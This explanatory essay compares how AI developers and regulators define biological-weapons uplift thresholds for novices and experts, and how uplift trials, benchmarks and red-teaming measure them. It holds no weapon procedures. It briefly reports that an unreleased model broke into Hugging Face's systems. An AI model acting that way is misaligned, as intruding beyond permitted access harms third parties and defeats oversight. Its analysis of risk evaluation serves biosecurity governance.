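# Biological weapons thresholds for AI: help to novices, help to experts, and whether experts can still judge the models

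## What an uplift threshold is and how it is tested

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text, including a good deal of biology. A model that helps a student understand a failed experiment might also help somebody make a biological weapon, so the companies that develop the most capable models test them for this. Specialists in virology and neighbouring fields write many of the tests and grade many of the answers. It therefore matters whether a model becomes dangerous in biology before or after specialists lose the ability to judge its answers. Specialists can still recognise the danger if it comes before, but if it comes after, developers will need a way to detect it that does not depend on a specialist knowing whether an answer is right.

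Both halves of the question depend on what "dangerous" means. Developers define it in their safety policies with a capability threshold, which describes an ability that requires stronger safeguards once a model has it. In biology, this ability is usually "uplift", which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with a stated baseline, such as the internet alone.

### What a capability threshold does

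The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a threshold as an if-then commitment. If a model can meaningfully help beginners make biological weapons, for example, the developer tightens security, restricts what the model will do for users and monitors its use in real time. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first write a threat model, an account of how a model could contribute to severe harm. They then derive a measurable threshold from it, and the company holds back any model that crosses the threshold until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a developer may likewise proceed if the model falls below the threshold, or if it is above the threshold and adequate safety measures are in place.

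Nobody can reliably estimate the risk itself, such as the yearly probability of an attack that kills thousands, so developers set thresholds for model capabilities instead. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an association of AI developers, treats this as a compromise: capability thresholds track harm less directly than a risk threshold would, but developers can measure them. The brief acknowledges that information alone does not make a weapon, since a person also needs a laboratory and materials. Crossing the threshold is therefore a reason for further assessment or stronger safeguards, not a forecast that an attack will follow.

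Setting the threshold in advance lets a company limit precautions to the models that need them. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) proposes "tripwire" capabilities so that a company can contain the risk without imposing difficult and costly precautions on models that do not pose it. Safeguards also take time to build, and a developer who starts on them after the test results come in is late. Finally, a company that chooses its threshold after seeing the results, with a launch date set and competitors close behind, can nearly always find a reason to set it just above what its model can do.

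Individual experiments also need a threshold set in advance. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, point out that even a controlled study is difficult to interpret without one. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) But a threshold set in advance can still be vague. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the policies set the threshold at "significant" or "meaningful" help and leave developers to judge how much that is.

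### Novices, experts and the threats they might make

A novice is a person with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, and no specialist laboratory experience. An expert has doctoral-level training and laboratory practice in the relevant field, so a doctorate in plant genetics does not make someone an expert on human viruses. Many people fall between the two definitions, such as technicians with a few years of laboratory experience.

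Studies differ on who counts as a novice. Gupta and colleagues admit people to the biological part of their study only if they have completed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science. They exclude anyone who has finished a biology degree, although the definition above would count a biology graduate as a novice. Two trials of novices can therefore test noticeably different people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, calls for evaluators to state how they turned "novice" into a recruitment rule.

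Threats can also be known or novel. A known threat is one that already exists and that scientists have described, such as a pathogen found in nature. A novel threat is one that nobody has yet made, such as an organism engineered to be more dangerous than its natural relatives. Advice about a novel threat can be harder to grade because assessors may not have existing work to compare it with, as they do for a known threat.

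The last term to define is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn at the bench. Some of it is missing from written methods only because the people who have it take it for granted, and they could explain it if asked. A language model might have learned that part. The rest is manual and visual skill, including the dexterity to handle tiny volumes and the habit of keeping samples free of contamination. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, argue that written tests do not capture these skills. How far a model can substitute for them is one of the main disputes about help to novices.

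### Uplift as a comparison

People use the word "uplift" loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several competing meanings, including any increase in human performance from access to AI, the help AI gives specifically to bad actors, and the improvement of one model version over the previous one. Only the first two concern what a person can do, and both require a comparison.

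Take an invented example. Two groups of 100 novices attempt the same harmless laboratory task. One group has the internet and 10 people succeed; the other has the internet and a model, and 20 succeed. There are two ways to express the uplift:

- as a ratio, 20/100 divided by 10/100, which is 2;
- as a difference, 20% minus 10%, which is 10 percentage points.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it as the main measure, because a ratio has no units and can be compared across very different tasks. The ratio can mislead on its own. It is 2 when the success rate rises from 10% to 20%, and also when it rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. If 1,000 people tried, the first increase would add 100 successes on average and the second would add 0.1.

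The ratio is also undefined when nobody succeeds without the model, because the denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as infinite and as a sign that the model has made something newly possible, which they think warrants the highest level of scrutiny. That is reasonable if the true unaided success rate is zero, but a small study cannot establish this. If 14% of novices could do the task unaided, a group of 20 would still have no successes about one time in twenty.

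Even in the simple example, the size of the effect is uncertain. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from roughly 0 to 20 percentage points for the difference, and from about 1 to about 4 for the ratio. So when a study of this size finds a doubling, the data are also compatible with almost no effect or a quadrupling.

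How a developer should act on such a result depends on which mistake is worse. A standard test puts the p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if the model made no difference, just under 0.05. That passes the conventional limit of 0.05, which Vaccaro and colleagues keep, but fails the stricter 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for novel claims. The stricter limit guards against believing in effects that do not exist. Vaccaro and colleagues worry about the opposite error, missing a model that helps a malicious person past a catastrophic threshold. They want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift worth worrying about, and a separate test of whether the data rule out such an uplift before anyone calls a model safe. Their priority seems better for decisions about safeguards, because a false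 alarm leads only to some expense and inconvenience. Under either limit, failing to find a significant difference does not show that the model provides no uplift.

### How the baseline changes the answer

So far the comparison has been with the internet alone. The next example, also with invented figures, keeps the model's result at 20 successes in 100 but changes what the other group can use.

| What people have without the model | Successes in 100 | Ratio | Difference |
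|---|---|---|---|
| Printed textbooks only | 2 | 10 | 18 points |
| The internet as it was in a fixed past year | 10 | 2 | 10 points |
| Today's internet, with AI-written answers in search results | 16 | 1.25 | 4 points |
| A rival model that anyone can download | 20 | 1 | 0 points |

The model is the same in all four rows, but its uplift ranges from tenfold to none. A claim of uplift is therefore nearly meaningless without a baseline.

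Developers disagree about the counterfactual baseline, which is the set of tools a person is assumed to have without the model. The Frontier Model Forum finds that some policies fix it at a past year, while others use whatever is publicly available now. Suppose that five successive models raise the number of people who succeed from 10 to 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. Each release adds only 2 successes over its predecessor, so none looks alarming, but the last one doubles the original number. A researcher interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) called this a "boiling frog" problem. A fixed baseline avoids it but becomes less and less like the tools people actually have. Both baselines are legitimate ways to measure different things, since a fixed one shows how much AI as a whole has changed what novices can do and a current one shows how much a particular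 release would add.

A test underestimates uplift when the comparison group gets help from AI, whether by cheating or by accident. If a quarter of the unaided group in the first example secretly used a model and did as well as the group that had one, the expected number of successes without a model would rise from 10 to 12.5, and the measured ratio would fall from 2 to 1.6. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expects cheating to be a bigger problem in uplift tests than in drug trials, where patients in the control group can rarely obtain the drug themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that even honest participants may encounter AI, because search engines now include it and websites publish AI-written text.

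### Four kinds of evidence

A **benchmark** is a set of questions or tasks that evaluators give to the model alone. They usually score the replies automatically against an answer key that question writers and reviewers fixed in advance. A troubleshooting benchmark, the kind most relevant to tacit knowledge, consists of questions about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Evaluators directly observe how often the model agrees with the key. They have to infer that the key is correct and that a novice would think to ask the question, recognise a good answer among bad ones, and be able to carry it out.

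In **expert red-teaming**, specialists converse with the model as an adversary might and try to get dangerous help from it. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this from benchmarks because it is interactive and is used to look for risks that no one had listed. It directly shows what the model wrote for a skilled questioner and what that specialist thought of it, but readers have to infer whether a novice would have got as far. They also have to infer uplift, because red-team reports, as Vaccaro and colleagues observe, rarely measure what a motivated person could have done with a search engine.

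An **uplift trial** compares people who have a model with people who do not, ideally after assigning them at random, so that the groups differ only by chance and by the model. It is the only one of the four methods that measures uplift itself. Gupta and colleagues separate two forms of uplift: help in writing a plan from scratch, and help in improving a plan that the participant has already written without the model. They measure the first by comparing different groups, and the second by comparing the same people's work on two successive days. Nobody spends a second day without the model, so some of any improvement may come from the additional time.

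A trial measures the difference between groups for one task, one model and one set of volunteers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for reporting such a result without overstating it. For the invented example, it would read: among novices attempting this task, access to this model raised the success rate by an estimated 10 points (interval 0 to 20) compared with the internet alone, over the period of the study, and any broader claim needs more evidence. Much of what a developer wants to know is broader. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they study students and professionals instead. A null result for one route to a harmful end is little evidence about the routes that the study left out. People may also get much better at using a model in the months after a trial ends.

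In a **laboratory test of an outcome**, people carry out a harmless procedure that resembles a step of concern, with or without a model, instead of giving written answers, and assessors check whether the procedure succeeded. Researchers can build such a test into an uplift trial, as Hong and colleagues did. Their participants worked towards stated objectives in a real laboratory for eight weeks, and assessors who did not know which participants had a model judged success by criteria set beforehand. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends measuring success at many points, since a single pass or fail verdict hides how far people got. Researchers observe directly whether the harmless procedure worked, but they must infer what that result implies for the dangerous task because ethics and safety rule out testing it directly.

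The methods also differ in how much they rely on specialists' judgment. Specialists settle a benchmark's answer key in advance, while in a red-team exercise they use their judgment as they test the model. An uplift trial may depend on specialists just as much. Where participants produce written plans, as in the study by Gupta and colleagues, panels of specialists score each plan for accuracy and completeness and estimate its chance of success. All of these judgments become doubtful if a model writes things that specialists can no longer assess. A laboratory outcome is more reliable because a sample can be measured against a criterion even if nobody understood the advice behind it. Specialists still have to choose the stand-in task and decide what counts as success.

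## How safety policies define help to novices and help to experts

Anthropic and OpenAI each set two thresholds for AI help with biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one, the novice threshold, if it can help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the upper one, the expert threshold, if it can help highly trained people make a novel weapon. The two policies are broadly similar, but their exact wording differs enough that a model could reach one company's threshold without reaching the other's corresponding threshold.

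### Anthropic's two thresholds

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, a model crosses the novice threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic gives an undergraduate STEM degree as an example of such a background. In its reports on individual models, Anthropic calls this threshold CB-1 and the expert threshold CB-2.

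The degree in the CB-1 definition can be in any technical subject, so a software engineer who last studied biology at school qualifies. The help has to extend to deployment, so a model that could help a novice make an agent but not deploy it would arguably fall short of the threshold. Only the heading, "Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production", limits the threshold to known weapons, because the definition under it would also cover novel ones. Anthropic gives no baseline for CB-1, so two evaluators who choose different comparisons could disagree about whether the same model meets it.

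For CB-2, Anthropic stops talking about help. A model crosses this threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. The test is whether a well-resourced team with the model could do everything from designing the agent to deploying it, when it would otherwise have to recruit "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". Footnotes explain the terms:

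- The weapon must have the potential to cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse.
- A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top international programmes. Anthropic says it has in mind teams that real attackers could plausibly assemble.
- The "small number" of specialists is, for example, hundreds.
- "Otherwise" refers to a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

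CB-2 therefore depends on whether a model can replace a person. Suppose a team can do everything except one stage, for which it needs a leading specialist. A model that handles that stage lets the team finish, so it crosses the threshold. A model that makes every member of the team twice as fast but leaves that stage undone does not cross the threshold, even though it provides a lot of uplift in the ordinary sense.

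CB-2 also requires less skill than the term "world-leading" might suggest. If hundreds of specialists can already do the work, a model can cross the threshold using only existing human knowledge.

Anthropic used to define the upper threshold differently. According to the version history in Anthropic (2026), the company added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". That threshold covered CBRN weapons in general. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. On 26 May 2026 it revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", according to the changelog. None of the July changes listed there concerns that threshold.

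The present wording is looser than the 2025 version about who receives the help, but stricter about what the help must achieve. Far more groups could raise a few million dollars and find some recent PhDs than could run a state weapons programme. But a model that merely sped up a state programme might have met the 2025 definition, whereas now it has to stand in for a missing specialist. It is hard to say whether the revision made the threshold easier or harder to reach overall, because that depends on whether a given model is better at speeding up a team's work or at supplying the one skill the team lacks.

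### OpenAI's High and Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold, High, if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" and compares the model's help with a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

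The word "relevant" in OpenAI's definition excludes some people whom Anthropic includes, such as the software engineer, whose technical background is hardly relevant. OpenAI's definition also covers only creating the threat, not deploying it, which makes High easier to reach in that respect. Anthropic refers to significantly helping novices, while OpenAI refers to enabling them. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100, Anthropic could reasonably call that significant help because the chance tripled. OpenAI could reasonably answer that the model had not "enabled" novices, since 97 in 100 would still fail. Neither company attaches a number to its wording.

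OpenAI's definition of High, its lower threshold, uses a 2021 baseline. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so everything that chatbots have added counts towards that threshold. Anthropic's definition of CB-2, its higher threshold, uses a 2023 baseline, which already includes a year of chatbots. Critical and CB-1 have no dates of their own, though a general OpenAI rule partly fills the gap for Critical. OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if people could not bring about the harm "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and without frontier AI.

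A model can reach Critical, OpenAI's upper threshold, in two ways. The first is to enable an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", comparable to a new agent in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's most dangerous class, which OpenAI characterises by high mortality and ease of transmission. The second is to complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a "regulated or novel biological threat" without intervention from any human, expert or novice, once someone has connected the model to tools and equipment. The second route also covers known agents, since regulated agents are already known.

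OpenAI does not define "expert", and a model can reach Critical by helping just one. Anthropic's CB-2 is easier to meet in that it involves a funded team, but harder in that the team has to reach deployment. A model that let a lone virologist design and build a dangerous new agent would meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, but it would meet Anthropic's definition of CB-2 only if a team could manage the remaining steps.

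The policies also differ in what happens when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI requires security controls and safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches High. At Critical, it commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. At CB-2, Anthropic would apply protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to a wider set of uses, identify the most worrying routes to harm, and give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response, but it does not plan to halt development. It recommends that the industry meet a higher standard, strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers, but says it cannot commit to following that standard unilaterally. A finding that a model has crossed the expert threshold would therefore restrict OpenAI more than Anthropic, which gives OpenAI more reason to contest the evidence.

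### Three tiers, and a rewrite in progress

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into three tiers for CBRN risk. The descriptions of Tier 2 and Tier 3 repeat those of High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework, and Tier 1 is below both thresholds.

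A Tier 1 model offers "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", or it "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts". The examples include finding relevant literature and giving general information that only an expert could act on. Although Tier 1 is the lowest tier, the examples also include troubleshooting common failures without prompting and giving step-by-step procedures with specific parameters.

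At Tier 2, the model's information is "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts", would be hard for a non-specialist to find online or in manuals, and allows accurate, successful troubleshooting. The difference between the tiers therefore depends partly on the reader. A biology graduate might need an expert to interpret an answer that a virologist could understand without help, so assigning an answer to a tier requires an assumption about who will use it.

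The wording of High and Critical may change soon. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The immediate causes were that an unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that another upcoming model seemed close to the Critical threshold for hacking. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that outside organisations are to take part in the revision.

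OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its framework by mid-November 2026. When it declared a model Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it still referred readers to the existing framework. It was still using the same labels on 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. A rewrite might keep the labels but change their definitions, so the biological wording of April 2025 is best read as provisional.

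### Google DeepMind, California and the European Union

Google DeepMind classifies people by their resources. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework has one threshold for CBRN weapons, which a model reaches if the uplift it gives to actors with low to medium resources, in a set of reference scenarios, adds expected harm on a severe scale. That description covers both a student and a doctoral virologist with little money, but it might exclude a rich group with no training, unless DeepMind counts skill as a resource. The framework has no separate threshold for experts or for novel weapons.

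California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) does not specify who is being helped. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "providing expert-level assistance" in the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This most naturally means help as good as an expert would give, whoever asks for it. The Act also sets a baseline by excluding information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. That baseline has no date, but like OpenAI's, it removes AI from the comparison.

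California's law sets a much lower threshold for catastrophic harm than the companies' own policies do. Its definition begins at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's version of this definition, in its Frontier Governance Framework, mentions only deaths and property damage. OpenAI's main policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under Californian law but fall well short of OpenAI's "severe harm". Anthropic says its use of "catastrophic" does not follow any statute. It uses the word for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

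The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, is broader still. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework takes its description of CBRN risk almost word for word from the code: a model might significantly lower "the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or significantly increase the impact they achieve. Lower barriers to entry sound like help to novices, and greater impact could mean help to people who were already capable. But the code does not specify how much training a malicious actor has, and it leaves developers to define the capability tiers they will test for.

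Neither legal text contains a novice threshold. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but it does not set those thresholds. A company can comply with the law and still set its first threshold at help to novices, provided that it says so and follows what it has published.

### Who is helped, what they make and how good the help is

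The definitions differ mostly in who is being helped, which weapon is involved and how good the help is. Hardly any two agree on all three.

| Definition | Who is helped | What they make | How good the help must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Weapons that could do catastrophic damage ("non-novel" in the heading) | "Significant"; no stated baseline |
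| Anthropic, CB-2 | A funded team with support from recent PhDs | Novel weapons on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Replaces one of a few hundred leading specialists; 2023 models as baseline |
| OpenAI, Tier 1 | Experts, where it names anyone | Not specified | Minimal advantage over public sources, minor uplift or lower barriers |
| OpenAI, High (also Tier 2) | Anyone with a basic relevant background | Known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful", and enough to enable them; 2021 tools as baseline |
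| OpenAI, Critical (also Tier 3), with an expert | An expert | A highly dangerous novel threat | Enough to enable development |
| OpenAI, Critical (also Tier 3), automated | Nobody | A regulated or novel biological threat | The model completes the cycle itself |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | CBRN weapons, in set scenarios | Adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| SB 53 | Anyone | CBRN weapons | "Expert-level" |
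| EU Code of Practice | Malicious actors | CBRN weapons or materials | Significantly lowers barriers or raises impact |

The definitions of the novice and expert thresholds do not guarantee that a model will reach the novice threshold first, although people often talk about the two as successive steps and the labels High and Critical encourage this. The expert threshold involves both a more skilled person and a novel weapon. A model that was excellent at designing new molecules but very poor at explaining laboratory work to a beginner could, in principle, reach it first. Developers expect the opposite order because of how general-purpose models have developed, but this expectation is empirical and could be wrong for a specialised model.

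Leaving aside the quality of the help, there are four combinations of person (novice or expert) and weapon (known or novel). Help to a novice with a known weapon is the novice threshold, and help to an expert with a novel weapon is the expert threshold. Neither company names help to a novice with a novel weapon, but this hardly matters, because a model that could help a biology graduate make a novel weapon from start to finish could presumably help a virologist do the same, and so would cross the expert threshold anyway.

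The same reasoning does not work for the fourth combination, helping experts make known weapons. A model that does this may be useless to novices, who cannot follow its advice, and may not help with novel weapons. It would then cross neither threshold, however much it helped experts.

### Help to an expert with a known agent

OpenAI comes closest to naming this case. Tier 1, the lowest on its scale, includes "lowers barriers to experts", but the word "minor" may or may not apply to that phrase. If it does, Tier 1 covers only small reductions in an expert's difficulties, and no tier covers large ones. Otherwise, Tier 1 covers large reductions too, along with models that are barely better than a search engine. On either reading, a model could save a trained virologist a year of failed attempts with a known pathogen without reaching Tier 2.

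A safety policy can track help to experts separately, as OpenAI's once did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated a model "medium" risk if it made existing experts better able to create a threat, and "high" risk if it enabled people with basic training to create one. OpenAI could still release a model rated medium, so the rating recorded help to experts but did little to restrict it. The 2025 version dropped the medium level and no longer records this help separately.

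Anthropic has no equivalent of Tier 1, because CB-1 covers help to people with a basic technical background and CB-2 requires a novel weapon. SB 53 does cover the case, because it counts expert-level assistance with a known agent regardless of who receives it. However, an expert might already be able to do most of what the model explains, and the exclusion for public information would remove some of the rest.

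The gap matters most before a model crosses the novice threshold. Until then, the developer can release it without the stronger biological safeguards, even if tests show that it helps specialists. Afterwards the gap narrows considerably, because the safeguards also apply to experts. For models past CB-1, Anthropic recommends that developers show convincingly that neither their products nor a stolen copy of the model would make "individual users and relatively small teams", which include experts, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. A filter that blocks dangerous questions about known pathogens also blocks them for professors and students alike.

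Even then, part of the gap remains. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters, and a researcher with a real laboratory and a legitimate reason to study pathogens is a natural candidate for an exemption. The policy is sensible because blocking legitimate biology has downsides. But the people most able to use a model's advice on known agents may also be the most likely to receive it unfiltered, so in their case protection comes from vetting and access controls. How serious the gap is depends on how many of them would misuse the help and how much a model adds to what they can already do. These two considerations are also developers' main reasons for starting with novices.

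### Cases that fit the definitions badly

OpenAI's policy defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which leaves unclear whether a doctor with no laboratory practice counts. Such a doctor knows a great deal about infectious disease but may have spent less time in a laboratory than a biology graduate. If a basic background is only the minimum, the definition covers the doctor, but it also covers every virologist. If it is also the maximum, the doctor is too well trained to be a novice, and neither company has a category for someone between novice and expert.

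The most sensible solution is to classify the doctor by task. The doctor is close to a novice at growing and handling microorganisms but close to an expert at understanding what a disease does to patients. If doctors succeed at a laboratory task with a model's help, this is some evidence that the model has crossed the novice threshold. It is weaker evidence than success by biology graduates, because the doctors may have understood parts of the advice that the graduates would have missed.

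A chemist with a doctorate and ten years at the bench who moves into biology has the opposite profile. She measures tiny volumes accurately, keeps good records and knows what a failed experiment looks like, but she has never kept cells alive. Both companies group chemical and biological weapons together, so under either policy she is an expert in one half of the category and less than an expert in the other. OpenAI also prioritises biological tests and uses their results as indicators for the whole category, so its rating may be a less reliable guide to how much a model could help her in chemistry.

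The chemist may also gain more from a model than a novice would. Much of what she lacks is written knowledge, which a language model can supply more easily than manual skill. She would learn less than a novice on the points she already understands, but she could act on more of the model's output. Under Anthropic's wording she has more than a basic technical background, so her success with a known biological agent would not clearly count towards CB-1. She would fall into the gap for experts with known agents, even though she is not an expert in the relevant field.

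Some cases are hard to classify because the weapon is neither clearly known nor clearly novel. For example, scientists may have published a theoretical description of a modified pathogen that nobody has ever made. OpenAI's examples for Tier 3 mention the "discovery of novel agents", which suggests that a model following a published idea would not count as discovering one. Anthropic's test is whether turning the idea into a weapon would still require one of the few hundred specialists. That seems the better test, since the difficulty of the work depends less on who first had the idea than on how much remains to be solved.

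The final example is a team of three people who finished their doctorates in virology last year. Each is an expert by any ordinary definition. With millions of dollars, they would closely resemble the team in Anthropic's footnote, and a model would cross CB-2 if it gave them the expertise of the leading specialist they lack. If one of their former supervisors, who is such a specialist, joined the team, they would already have that expertise. Their success would then be poor evidence of whether the model crosses CB-2, although the danger to the public would be at least as great.

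Without the money, the same three people no longer count as Anthropic's well-resourced team. OpenAI's policy does not require funding, so a model that enabled even one of them to develop a highly dangerous novel agent would reach Critical. Under Anthropic's policy, the evaluator has to infer that if three people with little money can develop such an agent, a team with millions surely could, provided that the team could also manage deployment. The reverse does not follow, because a model that is useful only with expensive equipment and staff could cross CB-2 without helping the three graduates on their own.

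A model might save experts many months of failed experiments with a known pathogen, but CB-1, CB-2 and High would not cover that help, however well funded the experts are. Critical would apply only if the model could do the entire job without them.

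## Why the first threshold is set at novices

Developers set the first threshold at novices because there are so many of them. A virologist can do more with a model's advice than a biology graduate can, but there are few virologists, and almost none of them want to kill anyone. A model that brings everyone with a science degree closer to a virologist's ability also helps the few graduates who want to kill people.

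### Intent and ability

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, sets out the reasoning at length. It has four premises:

1. Killing many people with a biological weapon takes both intent and ability.
2. Few people have the ability.
3. Few people have the intent, and it may be even rarer among those with the ability.
4. A good enough model gives the ability to people who lack it, whatever their intent.

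If all four are true, very few people today have both the intent and the ability, and such a model would increase their number. Amodei worries most about the "disturbed loner" who wants to kill but lacks the skill or discipline. A model could raise that person to the level of a doctoral virologist. He suspects that there are many malicious but otherwise average people, and only one of them has to succeed.

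The second premise has good support. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, reports that, according to biosecurity specialists, the work takes knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently includes at least one step where people get stuck. Most of the ways a model could help involve repeated exchanges over a long period. Amodei compares this to technical support that lasts for weeks or months.

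The third premise, that harmful intent is rarer among experts than among novices, has weaker support. Amodei's evidence for it is a description of the typical expert as someone with a promising career, a stable personality and a lot to lose. That description is plausible, but it doesn't measure how common harmful intent is among experts. The argument doesn't need this premise, though. Most people are novices, so even if intent were equally common in both groups, most people with intent would be novices.

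Trials with novices try to measure whether models can do what the fourth premise requires. Many security specialists already find it credible. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. They named lower barriers for less-skilled actors and states as the main threat. RAND, a research organisation, shares the concern. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), part of the problem is that AI "expands the field of players". These are informed opinions rather than measurements, but they show that people outside the companies share the worry.

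### The argument in numbers

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the number of people. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose that there are 10 million novices and 30,000 experts, and that one person in a million in each group intends to carry out an attack and tries. The number of successful attacks that a model adds, on average, is

people × share with intent × rise in the chance of success.

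| Group | People | People with intent | Chance of success without and with the model | Successes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10 million | 10 | 0 to 1% | 0.1 |
| Experts | 30,000 | 0.03 | 10% to 20% | 0.003 |
| Novices, if the model helps them less | 10 million | 10 | 0 to 0.01% | 0.001 |

In the first two rows, the model raises each expert's chance of success by ten times as many percentage points as each novice's. Novices still add about 33 times as many expected successes, because there are 333 times as many of them. The model raises the total expected number of successes from 0.003, all from experts, to 0.106, with 94% from novices.

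The order reverses in the third row, where the model helps only one novice in 10,000 succeed and novices add a third as many successes as experts do. The two groups add the same number when the model helps three novices in 10,000 (0.03%) succeed. Below that rate, a developer who cared only about the number of successful attacks should worry about experts first.

A small amount of help to novices can outweigh a large amount of help to experts, provided that it enables some novices to make a biological weapon. A model that makes novices much better informed but leaves all of them stuck at the same step does not increase the number of people who can make one. The argument therefore does not show that help to novices always matters more.

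### What nobody knows

The number of people in each group is the only quantity in the calculation that is easy to estimate. Nobody knows how many people in either group have the intent, or how many of those would ever try.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that people who intend a biological attack may not attempt one. Violent people may be put off because they could infect themselves and would find it hard to hit a chosen target. The months of work may also require more patience than most disturbed people have. In the invented example, if only one malicious novice in 100 persisted but all the experts did, novices would add 0.001 successes instead of 0.1, and experts would again come first. Amodei replies that motives change and that ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. He calls the reluctance of attackers "very flimsy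 protection". That seems right as a reason for precaution, but it leaves open whether one in two or one in 1,000 would persist.

The number of attempts may also depend on the model. *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism* proposes treating capability as a cost rather than something a person either has or lacks. A model that makes each attempt cheaper could then lead to more attacks, even if the chance of success per attempt stayed the same, because people would try more often. Publicity could also encourage attempts, which is why Anthropic withholds details of the threats it prioritises.

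The chance of success is the quantity researchers can study best, though only through harmless stand-in tasks. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that uncertain biological data and the role of tacit knowledge in laboratory work also make uplift hard to quantify.

Finally, the calculation counts attacks rather than deaths, and an expert's attack could well be worse than a novice's. In the first two rows of the table, the expected harm from experts would exceed that from novices if an expert's attack killed more than 33 times as many people. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) lists accessibility and sophistication as separate ways in which AI could increase the risk of misuse. The argument from the number of actors concerns only accessibility. Amodei himself notes that experts might become able to cause destruction on a larger scale.

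In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) tries to replace invented figures with estimates. He combines historical case studies, expert elicitation and forecasts based on comparable past events to model what would follow if 10 percentage points more STEM undergraduates became capable. This is the right kind of exercise, because people who disagree about the risk then have to say which number they disagree about. It can't remove the uncertainty about intent, though, because there have been so few attacks.

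### The case for watching experts first

Partial help can be enough for an expert, who may be stuck at only one stage, whereas a novice needs a model to make up for weakness at nearly every stage.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a project has ten independent steps and fails if any of them fails. An expert has a 90% chance at nine steps and a 20% chance at the tenth, so the chance of finishing is about 8%. If a model raises the chance at the tenth step to 90%, the chance of finishing rises to about 35%. A novice with a 50% chance at every step has about a 0.1% chance of finishing, and raising one step to 90% increases that to less than 0.2%.

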